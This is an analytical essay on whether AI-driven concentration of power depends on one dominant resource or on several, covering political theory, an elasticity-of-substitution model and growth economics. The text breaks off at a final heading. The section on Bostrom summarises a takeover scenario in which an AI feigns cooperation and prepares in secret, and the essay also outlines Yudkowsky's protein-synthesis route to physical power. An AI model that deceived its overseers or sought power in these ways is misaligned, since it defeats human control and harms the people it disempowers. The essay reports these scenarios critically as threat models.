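# Does concentration of power need one dominant resource, or several sources of returns?

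## What the question asks

Concentration of power is a rise in the share of power held by one actor or a small group. Political theorists and sociologists have long argued over how it happens, and in particular over whether a single resource (land, money, an army, the public's faith) can bring its holder all the others. Artificial intelligence is a new case in this argument. Some writers expect whoever leads in AI to end up with most of the power. Others expect the leader to be held back by a shortage of something else, such as chips, energy, soldiers, legal authority or people's consent.

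Suppose a company has by far the best AI in the world, but rents most of its chips and has no army, and no courts or police to enforce its orders. The government has plenty of chips, soldiers, courts and tax revenue, but its AI is second-rate. The company can sell its AI's work, buy chips with the proceeds, and perhaps design weapons that the government's engineers could not. The government can ban the sales, cut off the electricity, or send officers to the data centre to seize the model. Which of them becomes more powerful depends largely on how fast the company can use its lead to get what it lacks, and on whether the government acts before then.

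In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs treat a recent dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks could appear. They list taking control of AI systems by policy, force or coercion as one way an actor could gain an AI advantage overnight. In that case, the actor that already has the force gets the best AI.

### Terms

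Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including by getting others to act. Part of this is "power to", as when a tractor lets a farmer plough more land without anyone having to obey. The rest is "power over", the ability to make other people do things. Stead and Hobbs define power in nearly the same way, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, who stressed getting one's way against resistance. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, starts with only power over, then broadens his definition by separating distributive power, which people exercise over others, from collective power, which they gain by cooperating. Between 1900 and 2010 the world's population grew from 1.6 billion to almost 7 billion, and the average lifespan doubled. Mann counts this as a colossal gain in collective power, though the figures alone don't show who gained power over whom.

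Concentration of power depends on each actor's share of the total, so if the total doubles and one actor's power doubles with it, power has not become more concentrated. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". This describes a larger total, which could go to many people or to very few. Power in general has no unit, so "share of power" is partly a figure of speech, but shares of particular resources, such as chips or votes, are easier to count. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI enables one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

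A resource is anything an actor can hold and use to gain power, such as AI capability, chips, money, armed force, public office, information, or the loyalty of others. Conversion means using one resource to get another, as when a donor uses money to gain influence over a minister. A dominant resource is one that its holder can use to obtain the other resources.

Returns are the power or further resources an actor gains from a given addition to what it holds. They are increasing when doubling the holding more than doubles the gain. A party that goes from 30 to 60 per cent of the seats in a parliament goes from losing most votes to winning every ordinary one. Going from 60 to 90 per cent adds much less, so returns can increase over one range and flatten over the next.

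A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the resource that limits the result. A firm with 10,000 chips and electricity for only 4,000 of them gains nothing from buying more chips. Electricity is the binding constraint, and the chips are slack, meaning the firm has more than it can use. How much a surplus of one resource makes up for a shortage of another varies by case, and economists have a formula for it.

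A bottleneck limits what an actor can do, but it may not reduce the actor's relative lead over its rivals. Suppose the leader can run 100,000 chips and its nearest rival 10,000, and a power shortage halves both figures. The leader loses the use of 50,000 chips but can still run ten times as many as its rival. Its relative lead shrinks only if the shortage affects it proportionally more, for instance because the largest data centres exhaust the local grid first. Anyone who relies on scarce chips or energy to prevent concentration therefore has to show that the scarcity limits the leader proportionally more than its rivals.

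### The two theses

According to the single-resource thesis, a large enough lead in one resource is sufficient to concentrate power. In the AI debate that resource is usually intelligence, on the grounds that it helps with almost any task, including getting whatever else an actor lacks. On this view, an actor short of money or chips can have its AI earn money, design better chips, or get more work out of the old ones. AI can also do AI research, so the lead may widen before anyone else reacts.

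Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025) summarises an essay that makes an extreme version of this argument. According to the essay, as AI becomes more general and autonomous, it stops granting power to its users, as a tool does, and begins to absorb power from them. A conflict with a superintelligence would be "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints", because humans could not match the speed, complexity or depth of its thought. In this version, the AI itself holds the power, and the company that built it loses along with everyone else. The argument also depends on a very large gap between humans and the AI, so it gives little reason to think that a developer whose model is a year ahead of its competitors would win against them, or against a state, regardless of constraints.

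According to the several-sources thesis, power grows from returns in many fields, and a lead in one is not enough. Bertrand Russell gave an early statement of this thesis in *Power* (1938). He compared power in social science to energy in physics. It takes many forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and no single form is the source of the others. Military historians had treated armies as basic, and in Russell's day it was fashionable to treat wealth that way. He thought both views equally mistaken. He did not consider propaganda basic either. It can create irresistible power if it makes opinion almost unanimous, but people with soldiers or money can use them to impose or pay for propaganda of their own.

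The way developers improve AI models supports the thesis. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) starts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to build it. More intelligence takes more computing, data and electricity, so AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. A lead in AI is therefore partly a lead in computing, data and electricity. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) raises the related objection that intelligence and power are different properties.

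Russell's analogy between power and energy supports the single-resource thesis more than he seems to have noticed. If power changes form as readily as energy does, a large enough stock of any one resource is sufficient, even if no resource is more basic than the others. The several-sources thesis therefore requires that converting one resource into another be slow or wasteful, or that people who hold a different resource can block it. Much of the disagreement is about how easily resources can be converted.

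The single-resource thesis is also hard to test unless its defenders say how large a lead counts as "large enough". Otherwise they can explain away any case where a lead didn't concentrate power by calling that lead too small.

### Necessary, sufficient, or sufficient only when nothing else is scarce

People on both sides tend to run together questions about necessity, sufficiency and background conditions, which can have different answers.

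One question is whether power can concentrate without a dominant resource, meaning one that commands the rest. A ruling family might hold somewhat more land than its rivals, somewhat better troops and somewhat closer ties to the clergy, and end up on top through the combination, even though none of these could be used to obtain the others. If that can happen, a dominant resource is not necessary for concentration. This is consistent with the single-resource thesis, which claims only that one resource can be enough. But it would mean that keeping any one resource from becoming dominant does not rule out concentration.

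One question is whether a dominant resource is *sufficient* for concentration of power. The test case is an actor with a great lead in one resource and very little of anything else, whose opponents are free to use what they have. A company with the best AI but few chips comes close to this.

The question also asks whether a company's lead in AI brings it power only when *other constraints are slack*. If the company can rent as many chips as it likes, courts enforce its contracts, customers are eager and the government leaves it alone, its AI may bring it everything else. But the company would still depend on an affordable supply of chips, a legal system and a tolerant state, and an observer who overlooked these might conclude that AI was sufficient. Without them, the company might achieve little with the same lead. The same mistake is possible with historical cases, so before crediting one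 resource with a rise to power, one has to ask what else was cheap or abundant at the time.

A conditional answer is not especially reassuring, because if the other constraints are slack for a particular actor, the outcome is the same as if its one resource were sufficient by itself. The practical question is then which constraints are slack, for whom, and for how long.

### Walzer on monopoly and dominance

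In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer drew the distinction this debate most needs, between monopoly and dominance. A person or group has a *monopoly* of a good when they successfully hold it against all rivals. A good is *dominant* when having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. Walzer thought that different goods had been dominant in different periods, among them physical strength, religious or political office, landed wealth, capital and technical knowledge.

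A resource can be dominant without anyone having a monopoly of it. In a society where everything is for sale and thousands of people are rich, money is dominant but nobody monopolises it. Power there may be unequal without being held by one person. Likewise, if AI capability could buy everything else but ten rival firms had it in equal measure, its dominance would not by itself favour any one of them. A firm can also monopolise a good that isn't dominant because it buys little outside its own market.

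AI hardware shows why the difference between monopoly and dominance matters. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares come close to monopoly in Walzer's sense, or to a small oligopoly in the case of computing capacity. They are not evidence of dominance, which would require showing that control of chips also brings office, armed force or public loyalty.

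Walzer was concerned with justice, and he objected to dominance more than to monopoly. *Complex equality* (1999), an article on redistribution in South Africa, gives the example of people who use a monopoly of state power to gain control over the means of production. On Walzer's account, the monopoly becomes unjust only when its holders carry it over into another sphere. His rule, as the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)* gives it, is that nobody should receive one good merely because they possess another, without regard to what the first good means. A society that follows this rule has what he called *complex equality*. Citizens may be very unequal within each sphere, but standing in one sphere does not undercut anyone's standing in another. A candidate who wins an election gets the office, but she does not also get better medical care, better schools for her children or better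 business opportunities. A caste society is the opposite extreme, with wealth, office, occupation and even food and clothing all following a single ranking.

Under this rule, separation would consist of barriers to conversion, such as a ban on buying votes. Because the rule concerns what ought to happen, it is not evidence that the spheres are in fact separate. Walzer also saw that, even if the rule were followed, the same people might succeed in sphere after sphere by each sphere's own standards and accumulate goods without any improper conversion. That would be concentration without a dominant resource, which supports answering "no" to the question of whether one is necessary. Complex equality remains contested as a theory of equality. Takahashi's thesis at the Central European University recounts that David Miller revised it in 1995 to explain why separate principles for separate goods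 should lead to equal status, and that Richard Arneson objected to both versions.

### Mann's four sources

Walzer's spheres are numerous and vary between societies. The most convenient shorter list is Mann's, which divides social power into four sources, each partly independent of the others.

*Ideological* power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Mohandas Gandhi led millions against British rule in India while owning almost nothing and holding no government office.

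*Economic* power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in custody despite his fortune.

Military power is the organisation of violence. *6 Sources of power*, a set of University of Sussex lecture notes on Mann, describes it as the bluntest form of power. In April 1951, President Truman issued an order dismissing General Douglas MacArthur as commander of the United Nations forces in Korea.

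*Political* power is the central regulation of life within a territory. Óscar Arias, twice president of Costa Rica, had political power but almost no military power, because the country had abolished its army in 1948.

The cases of MacArthur and Arias also suggest why Mann treats military and political power as separate, whereas Weber had combined them. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi disagreed with Mann and defended the older division of power into economic, political and ideological forms.

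Mann holds that no single source of power can by itself determine the overall structure of a society. He argues that the most effective power combines command with influence that spreads without command, and wide reach with deep commitment, and that no one source supplies all of these. Military power is strong on command, for example, while markets constrain people without anyone giving orders. This supports the several-sources thesis only indirectly, because Mann is explaining how whole societies take shape over decades, and a short contest between two actors could still be decided by one advantage. He also leaves the question of whether one source is ultimately primary to the end of his fourth volume.

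Most of the resources in the AI debate fit Mann's list. Money and chips are economic, armed force is military, office is political, and loyalty is largely ideological. AI capability has no obvious place. It most resembles science, which Mann calls anomalous: it has hugely increased what human groups can do together but has very little distributive power, or power over others, because scientists put their results at the service of people who hold other kinds of power. His example is nuclear physics, which ended up under the control of economic, political and military leaders. If AI follows that pattern, it will increase what people can do together, but power over others will stay mostly with those who already have money, office and force. The comparison with science is weakest in one respect: AI systems can increasingly act, unlike scientific discoveries. An owner who can set thousands of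 copies to work has less need of the officials, soldiers and employees through whom others have had to exercise power.

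## When one resource is enough, and when the scarcest one decides

How much power someone gains from owning many AI systems depends on how well those systems can replace the other resources the owner lacks. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one resource replaces another. The measure comes from production theory, where resources such as machines and labour produce output. Economists estimate it from data on quantities and prices, which don't exist for power, so the formula below is only an illustration, but it makes the two theses precise enough to compare.

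### Two resources in one formula

Suppose an actor's power $P$ depends on its AI capability, $x$, and on everything else it needs, $y$. The standard formula is

$$P = \left(a\,x^{r} + (1-a)\,y^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The weight $a$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much AI capability counts relative to everything else. The exponent $r$, which is at most 1, sets how well the two resources replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1, the two terms add up and either resource is enough on its own. As $r$ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls towards 0 and $P$ approaches the smaller of the two quantities, so with $x = 100$ and $y = 1$, power approaches 1. The formula divides by zero at $r = 0$, so economists use its limit there, $x^{a}y^{1-a}$, which has an elasticity of exactly 1.

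With an elasticity of 0.5, $r$ is −1. If both resources have equal weight and $x$ rises from 1 to 100 while $y$ stays at 1, power rises from 1 to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98.

| Elasticity | Power at x = 1 | Power at x = 10 | Power at x = 100 | Ceiling as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

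At an elasticity of 0.5, an actor with a hundred times its original AI capability is close to the most power that AI alone can give it. At 2, the same increase makes it thirty times as powerful. At 0.9 there is also a ceiling, but it is so high that it would hardly matter in practice, so it isn't enough to argue about whether a bottleneck exists.

If $y$ also rises to 100, power rises to 100 whatever the elasticity. This is the case where the other constraints are slack. So intelligence alone brings unlimited gains only if it can replace the other resources fairly easily (an elasticity of 1 or more) or if those resources are freely available; otherwise, the scarcest resource limits the gains.

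### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones has done the most to argue that the elasticity is low. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on William Baumol's idea of the cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while the share of slow-improving services grows. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the paper's model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity below 1. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They eventually do nearly all tasks, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. With an elasticity above 1, the result reverses, and accumulating machines is enough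 to make growth explode.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if one part of the economy became infinitely productive while the rest stayed as it was. If that part accounts for a share $s$ of GDP and the elasticity is $\sigma$, output rises by a factor of $(1/(1-s))^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. They then do the same for cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. The gain is less than 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 per cent at 0.5, and 238 per cent at 0.75. (The ceiling of 2 in the table above comes from the same formula, with a share of one half and an elasticity of 0.5.)

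Much therefore depends on the choice of elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They note that most estimates for capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that these set an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also respond to a shortage of labour by automating more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67, while estimates for AI research range from no substitution to easy substitution. The evidence for an elasticity below 1 in the economy as a whole is fairly good, but it comes from a period in which machines could do only some of the work. It also concerns output, so applying it to armies, courts and elections is a guess.

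Computers are the most suggestive precedent. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, Jones and Tonetti note, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3 per cent. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes more generally that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. If AI follows this pattern, then as it becomes abundant, whoever holds the things it can't replace will grow richer.

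That reading depends on there being many competing suppliers. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, and computers got cheap partly because several firms sold them. But an actor that was the only one with the best AI could ration access and keep the price high.

### What intelligence runs short of

For AI, the question is what belongs in $y$. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI might achieve if things go well, Dario Amodei suggests answering it by considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when one adds a little more intelligence. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

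He lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, which limits how fast experiments on them can run. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than existing methods can. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, habits and requirements for clinical trials. Fifth, the laws of physics limit, for example, how densely transistors can be packed.

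Amodei drew up this list mainly with medicine and economic development in mind, and the human constraints work differently in a struggle for power. He assumes an AI that respects the law and avoids harming people. Someone attempting a coup has already decided to ignore some of the laws that would stop a pharmaceutical company. Soldiers, officials and the public can still hold the plotter back, but only if they have the power to refuse. So the human constraints may be weakest for the actors who most need to be restrained.

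Amodei expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but he expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time. For example, AI could help scientists develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or design a better system of clinical trials. He thinks physical laws can't be overcome, and that some of the other limits will never disappear completely.

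### Using the plentiful resource to get the scarce one

The worked example held $y$ at 1, but an actor with 100 units of AI capability would try to get more of what it lacks. Suppose it can exchange AI capability for other resources at ten to one, for instance by selling AI services and hiring staff with the proceeds. If it gives up 50 units of $x$ for 5 units of $y$, its power rises from 1.98 to 10.7, even with an elasticity of 0.5. At fifty to one, the same 50 units would still nearly double its power, to 3.85. If it can convert as much as it likes at a constant rate, its power has no ceiling as its AI capability grows. A low elasticity therefore limits an actor only while it can't convert one resource into the other.

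An actor can also make the scarce resource go further. In their review of the economic literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why this tends to happen without anyone planning it. Machines accumulate as the economy grows and workers do not, so labour is scarcer, and the most profitable inventions tend to be those that get more out of each worker. Rising wages have a similar effect. If it is possible to build machines that do all human work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make building them profitable. They conclude that a period of rapid growth, in which labour's share of income collapses, is likely at some point.

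In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics, science, policing and national security as examples. He calls work *supplementary* if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. His examples include literature, hospitality and judicial work.

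Restrepo shows that such an economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Otherwise, it would produce ever more of some things but a fixed amount of other, essential ones, and it would gain by moving some computing to the neglected tasks. Once bottleneck work is automated, computing and human labour add together instead of multiplying. Total output is then a constant times the sum of all computing and all human work, with each person's work counted as the computing needed to replace it. This is the same exchange as in the worked example, measured here in computing. People may still do supplementary work, but it can't hold back growth.

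Jones and Restrepo disagree less about the theory than it may seem. Jones's weak links limit output as long as only people can supply them, and Restrepo assumes that computing can eventually supply everything. This is a strong assumption, because it covers both physical work, where he assumes computers can operate machines, and work that seems to require a human touch, such as therapy. He thinks enough computing could make up for any lack of human touch, though he accepts that this might cost too much to be worthwhile.

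His distinction also doesn't carry over neatly from output to power, because a resource that is supplementary for production can be a bottleneck for power. An economy may be able to grow indefinitely without more judges, but one judge can order a company to stop selling its model, and that order may affect the company's power more than a year of growth. The order's effect depends on whether people obey it, not on how much judicial work contributes to GDP.

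In Restrepo's model, nearly all income ends up with the owners of computing resources. Computing would then come close to being dominant in Walzer's sense, at least over anything money can buy. The model doesn't specify who owns the computers, so it leaves open whether anyone would monopolise computing. Restrepo mentions that computing could be treated as a public resource and its returns shared out.

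A few things can't be produced with more computing. Trammell and Korinek consider land and other natural resources. If machines can't substitute well for one of these, it eventually limits growth, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. They don't expect this soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the elasticity of substitution were 1 and land's share stayed at 5 per cent, full automation would still multiply the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

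Conversion also needs a willing seller. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, an actor with 100 units of AI capability and 1 unit of everything else could trade half its AI capability for 1 per cent more of $y$ and be about as powerful as before. Whoever controls $y$, such as a government that controls the electricity supply, can therefore ask an enormous price or refuse to sell. The leader hopes to find a substitute or a second supplier before it has to pay that price.

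### Constraints that bind for years and then give way

How long a constraint lasts matters as much as whether it exists. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas make further automation possible. In their slow version, machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across US business since 1950. In their fast version, they improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

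In the slow version, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. In the fast version, growth starts at about 4 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The model stops being usable at that point because nothing in it restrains growth any longer. (Jones's slides of May 2026 use newer simulations, in which growth in the fast version reaches 13 per cent by 2040.)

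They also vary the long-run outcome. Machines might eventually do every task, come ever closer without getting there, or permanently leave a few tasks to people, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia at night. If 5 per cent of tasks stay with people and the elasticity is 0.3, making machines infinitely good at the other 95 per cent multiplies output by only about 3.6. In the slow simulations, however, these outcomes look the same for the next 75 years, so people could see weak links hold back growth all their lives without learning whether the links were permanent.

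Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post replying to Jones, accepts the model but disputes the timing. The blogger expects that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task growth requires, which would push growth to at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links aren't human labour.

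The blogger has a point about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so miss most of what recent AI can do. The case for 2030 is much weaker. It assumes that a trend the research organisation METR measured in the length of tasks AI can complete will also hold for physical work, but almost all of METR's tasks are done on a computer. The claim about elasticity also goes too far. The blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and if other things can't easily replace energy, the elasticity matters as much as before.

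Economists also disagree about how scarce computing is relative to human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that all the computers in the world can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which makes the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Trammell and Korinek use a lower figure for the brain and calculate that, with software as efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. With estimates this far apart, nobody can predict with much confidence when computing will stop being the limit.

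How suddenly a constraint gives way also matters for the concentration of power. Restrepo compares two transitions. If computing is scarce, the economy automates tasks gradually, as it gains enough computing to run them. If computing is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, automation comes in jumps, because firms can adopt each new method everywhere at once. Restrepo is interested in the effect on wages, but the same difference would affect rivals. A government can watch a company build data centres over several years and decide how to respond. It may get no such warning of a new algorithm, and a company that already has the chips could turn its lead into power before anyone has time to respond. A slower transition helps others only if they use the delay to catch up or to secure what the leader needs.

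### A ceiling that rivals share

Jones, Restrepo, and Trammell and Korinek all write about how much richer a country becomes, and say little about whether one actor pulls ahead of another. A shared limit can leave a relative lead intact, as when the power shortage halved the chips of both the leader and its rival. The formula shows when a shared limit would change the lead.

When the elasticity is 0.5, as before, the ceiling is 2. Suppose a leader has $x = 100$ and its rival has $x = 1$, while both have $y = 1$. The leader's power is 1.98 and the rival's is 1. If they are the only two actors, the leader's share of total power is about two-thirds, up from half when they were equal. The leader's absolute gain is modest, and more AI alone can't add much to it. But the leader is now almost twice as strong as its rival, which could be enough to win if small advantages decide the contest.

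If the rival is instead a close follower with $x = 50$, its power is 1.96, and the leader, with twice the AI capability, has only 1 per cent more power. When the scarcest resource decides, having advanced AI can give an actor much more power than those without it, but barely more than others who have it. That would favour a small group of AI-rich companies or states over everyone else, and make it harder for any one of them to dominate the group.

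A shortage that hits everyone can narrow or widen the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader with $x = 100$ and the rival with $x = 1$ both lose half of their $y$. With an elasticity of 0.5, the leader's power falls from 1.98 times the rival's to 1.49 times, because the leader depended more heavily on the scarce resource. With an elasticity of 1, it stays at 10 times. With an elasticity of 2, it grows from about 30 times to 39, because the leader can fall back on its AI and the rival can't. So a shortage of energy or skilled staff narrows the AI leader's advantage only if AI can't easily replace them, and widens it if AI can.

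A leader can also widen its advantage by weakening its rival. In a working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because damaging a single link can break the chain. His example is a malicious user who uses an AI far better than any human at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the formula, if the leader's AI destroys nine-tenths of the rival's $y$, the rival's power falls from 1 to 0.18. The leader's power is still just below its ceiling, but it is now almost eleven times its rival's.

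## Does intelligence by itself bring power?

The worked examples assumed a fixed rate at which an actor could exchange AI capability for other resources. Writers who expect intelligence to bring power think the real rate would be extremely favourable, because human intelligence produced most of those other resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that intelligence brings power in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. He was answering people who say that success also takes qualities such as charisma, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have nowhere to get money. He replies that charisma comes from the brain too, and that humans invented both guns and money. Five million years ago, humans' ancestors were soft animals without claws or armour. They would have looked harmless, and the idea that their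 descendants would melt metal or manipulate DNA would have seemed absurd. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that an AI without a robot body can do little over the internet.

The essay shows that the other resources could not have existed without intelligence, but not that whoever has the most intelligence today can take those resources from the people who hold them. Money is an awkward example for Yudkowsky because he says it exists only as long as people believe in it, so an AI that earns money depends on others to accept it.

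### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison between species. In "Superintelligence" (2009), a short essay for the website Edge, he suggests that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast human civilisation develops. In his 2014 book of the same name, he asks how a system that starts with only cognitive advantages could acquire everything else. He lists six tasks and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is far enough ahead of everyone else at one of them.

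| Superpower | What the system could get with it |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | The other five superpowers |
| Strategy | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human supporters, and help from firms and governments |
| Hacking | Other people's computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technological research | Weapons, surveillance and other new tools |
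| Economic productivity | Money for influence, services and equipment |

Bostrom then sketches how an AI could take over. Programmers build an AI that still depends on them. It becomes better than them at designing AI, improves itself rapidly and acquires the other superpowers. Next it prepares in secret, perhaps by pretending to cooperate while it gains access to computers and money. It stops hiding once it is strong enough to win openly.

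By then the AI has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. Power can become highly concentrated long before anyone has such a lead. For example, a president could permanently abolish elections and still have no hope of ruling the world.

The AI needs secrecy because people who found out early could still stop it. So even in this scenario, intelligence isn't enough until the AI has converted it into other resources, and the outcome depends on how long that takes. Bostrom also points out that an AI with opponents needs to be strong relative to them, while one without opponents needs only a minimum level of ability. In his scenario, as in Yudkowsky's work, the AI itself gains the power. Its developer gains power only if the AI keeps doing what the developer wants.

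### From thinking to physical means

How quickly an AI could pull ahead depends on how much smarter it gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron causes on average $k$ new ones. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, $k$ reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared with a delay. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

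For an AI, a $k$ below 1 would mean that improvements soon became too hard to find. A $k$ slightly above 1 would produce something like ordinary economic growth, but faster, and a much higher $k$ would produce an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects an explosion. He argues that people have built up science and technology without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. He also points to human evolution, in which later gains in intelligence don't seem to have taken much longer than earlier ones. This is indirect evidence at best, because engineers don't work the way natural selection does.

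In his example of how such an AI could get physical power, the AI works out how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build molecular factories, which build faster processors.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved one part of this scenario, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Yudkowsky had suggested that if thought alone could solve this problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, but it hasn't. This doesn't refute his scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and not the general intelligence he had in mind. But AlphaFold also needed more than thought, because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

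Yudkowsky acknowledges that slow equipment can limit research. If astronomers could think twice as fast, he writes, they would only be twice as frustrated about telescope time. He doubts that most research is like astronomy, because most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' thinking limits progress more than equipment does. If machines did the thinking, equipment would become the bottleneck, and it would make sense to put most new investment into improving it. Building better equipment would still take longer than rewriting a program, so he accepts that equipment could limit an AI over short periods. He guesses that the delay would look short to outsiders. He also suggests a useful comparison with the weeks or months that a government needs to react.

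### Authority and trust

Much of the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that definitions in the cognitive sciences converge on the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls giving a similar definition in conversation. The other person replied that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody has ever been more intelligent than Stalin.

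If intelligence simply means achieving one's goals, it brings power by definition, and the claim can't be used to predict anything. But the definition isn't quite as empty as Patel suggests, because it covers "a wide range of environments", including many in which Stalin has no party or secret police. Yudkowsky's own definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also depends on how much computing a mind needs to get its results. On either definition a person can be intelligent without being powerful, so whether intelligence brings power is a question for evidence.

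Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and it gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that developers now mostly make AI better at tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks isn't closely related to power, though he doesn't deny that a machine could have Trump's skills and drives.

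This explains what makes a president powerful, but not how someone becomes president. The authority belongs to the office, and candidates have to compete for it with whatever abilities they have. If a machine could help someone win office, that person would gain authority even though the machine had none.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that intelligence isn't what holds economies back. He recalls an AI engineer who said that artificial general intelligence would soon bring clean water to cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay more, and unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Shop owners don't want the streets dug up, the finance minister has other priorities, and armed gangs make money by reselling water.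 An AI might understand these obstacles, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming them".

That goes too far, because people have sometimes overcome such problems. Ek Sonn Chan took over Phnom Penh's water authority in 1993, installed meters and made powerful customers pay. This took political skill, some of which an AI adviser might supply, but he also had the prime minister's backing. Someone who wants to rule the city faces different obstacles from someone who wants to provide clean water, and could, for example, hire the gangs.

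In a later podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines. If he is right, an AI could gain authority without a struggle.

### One ability or many

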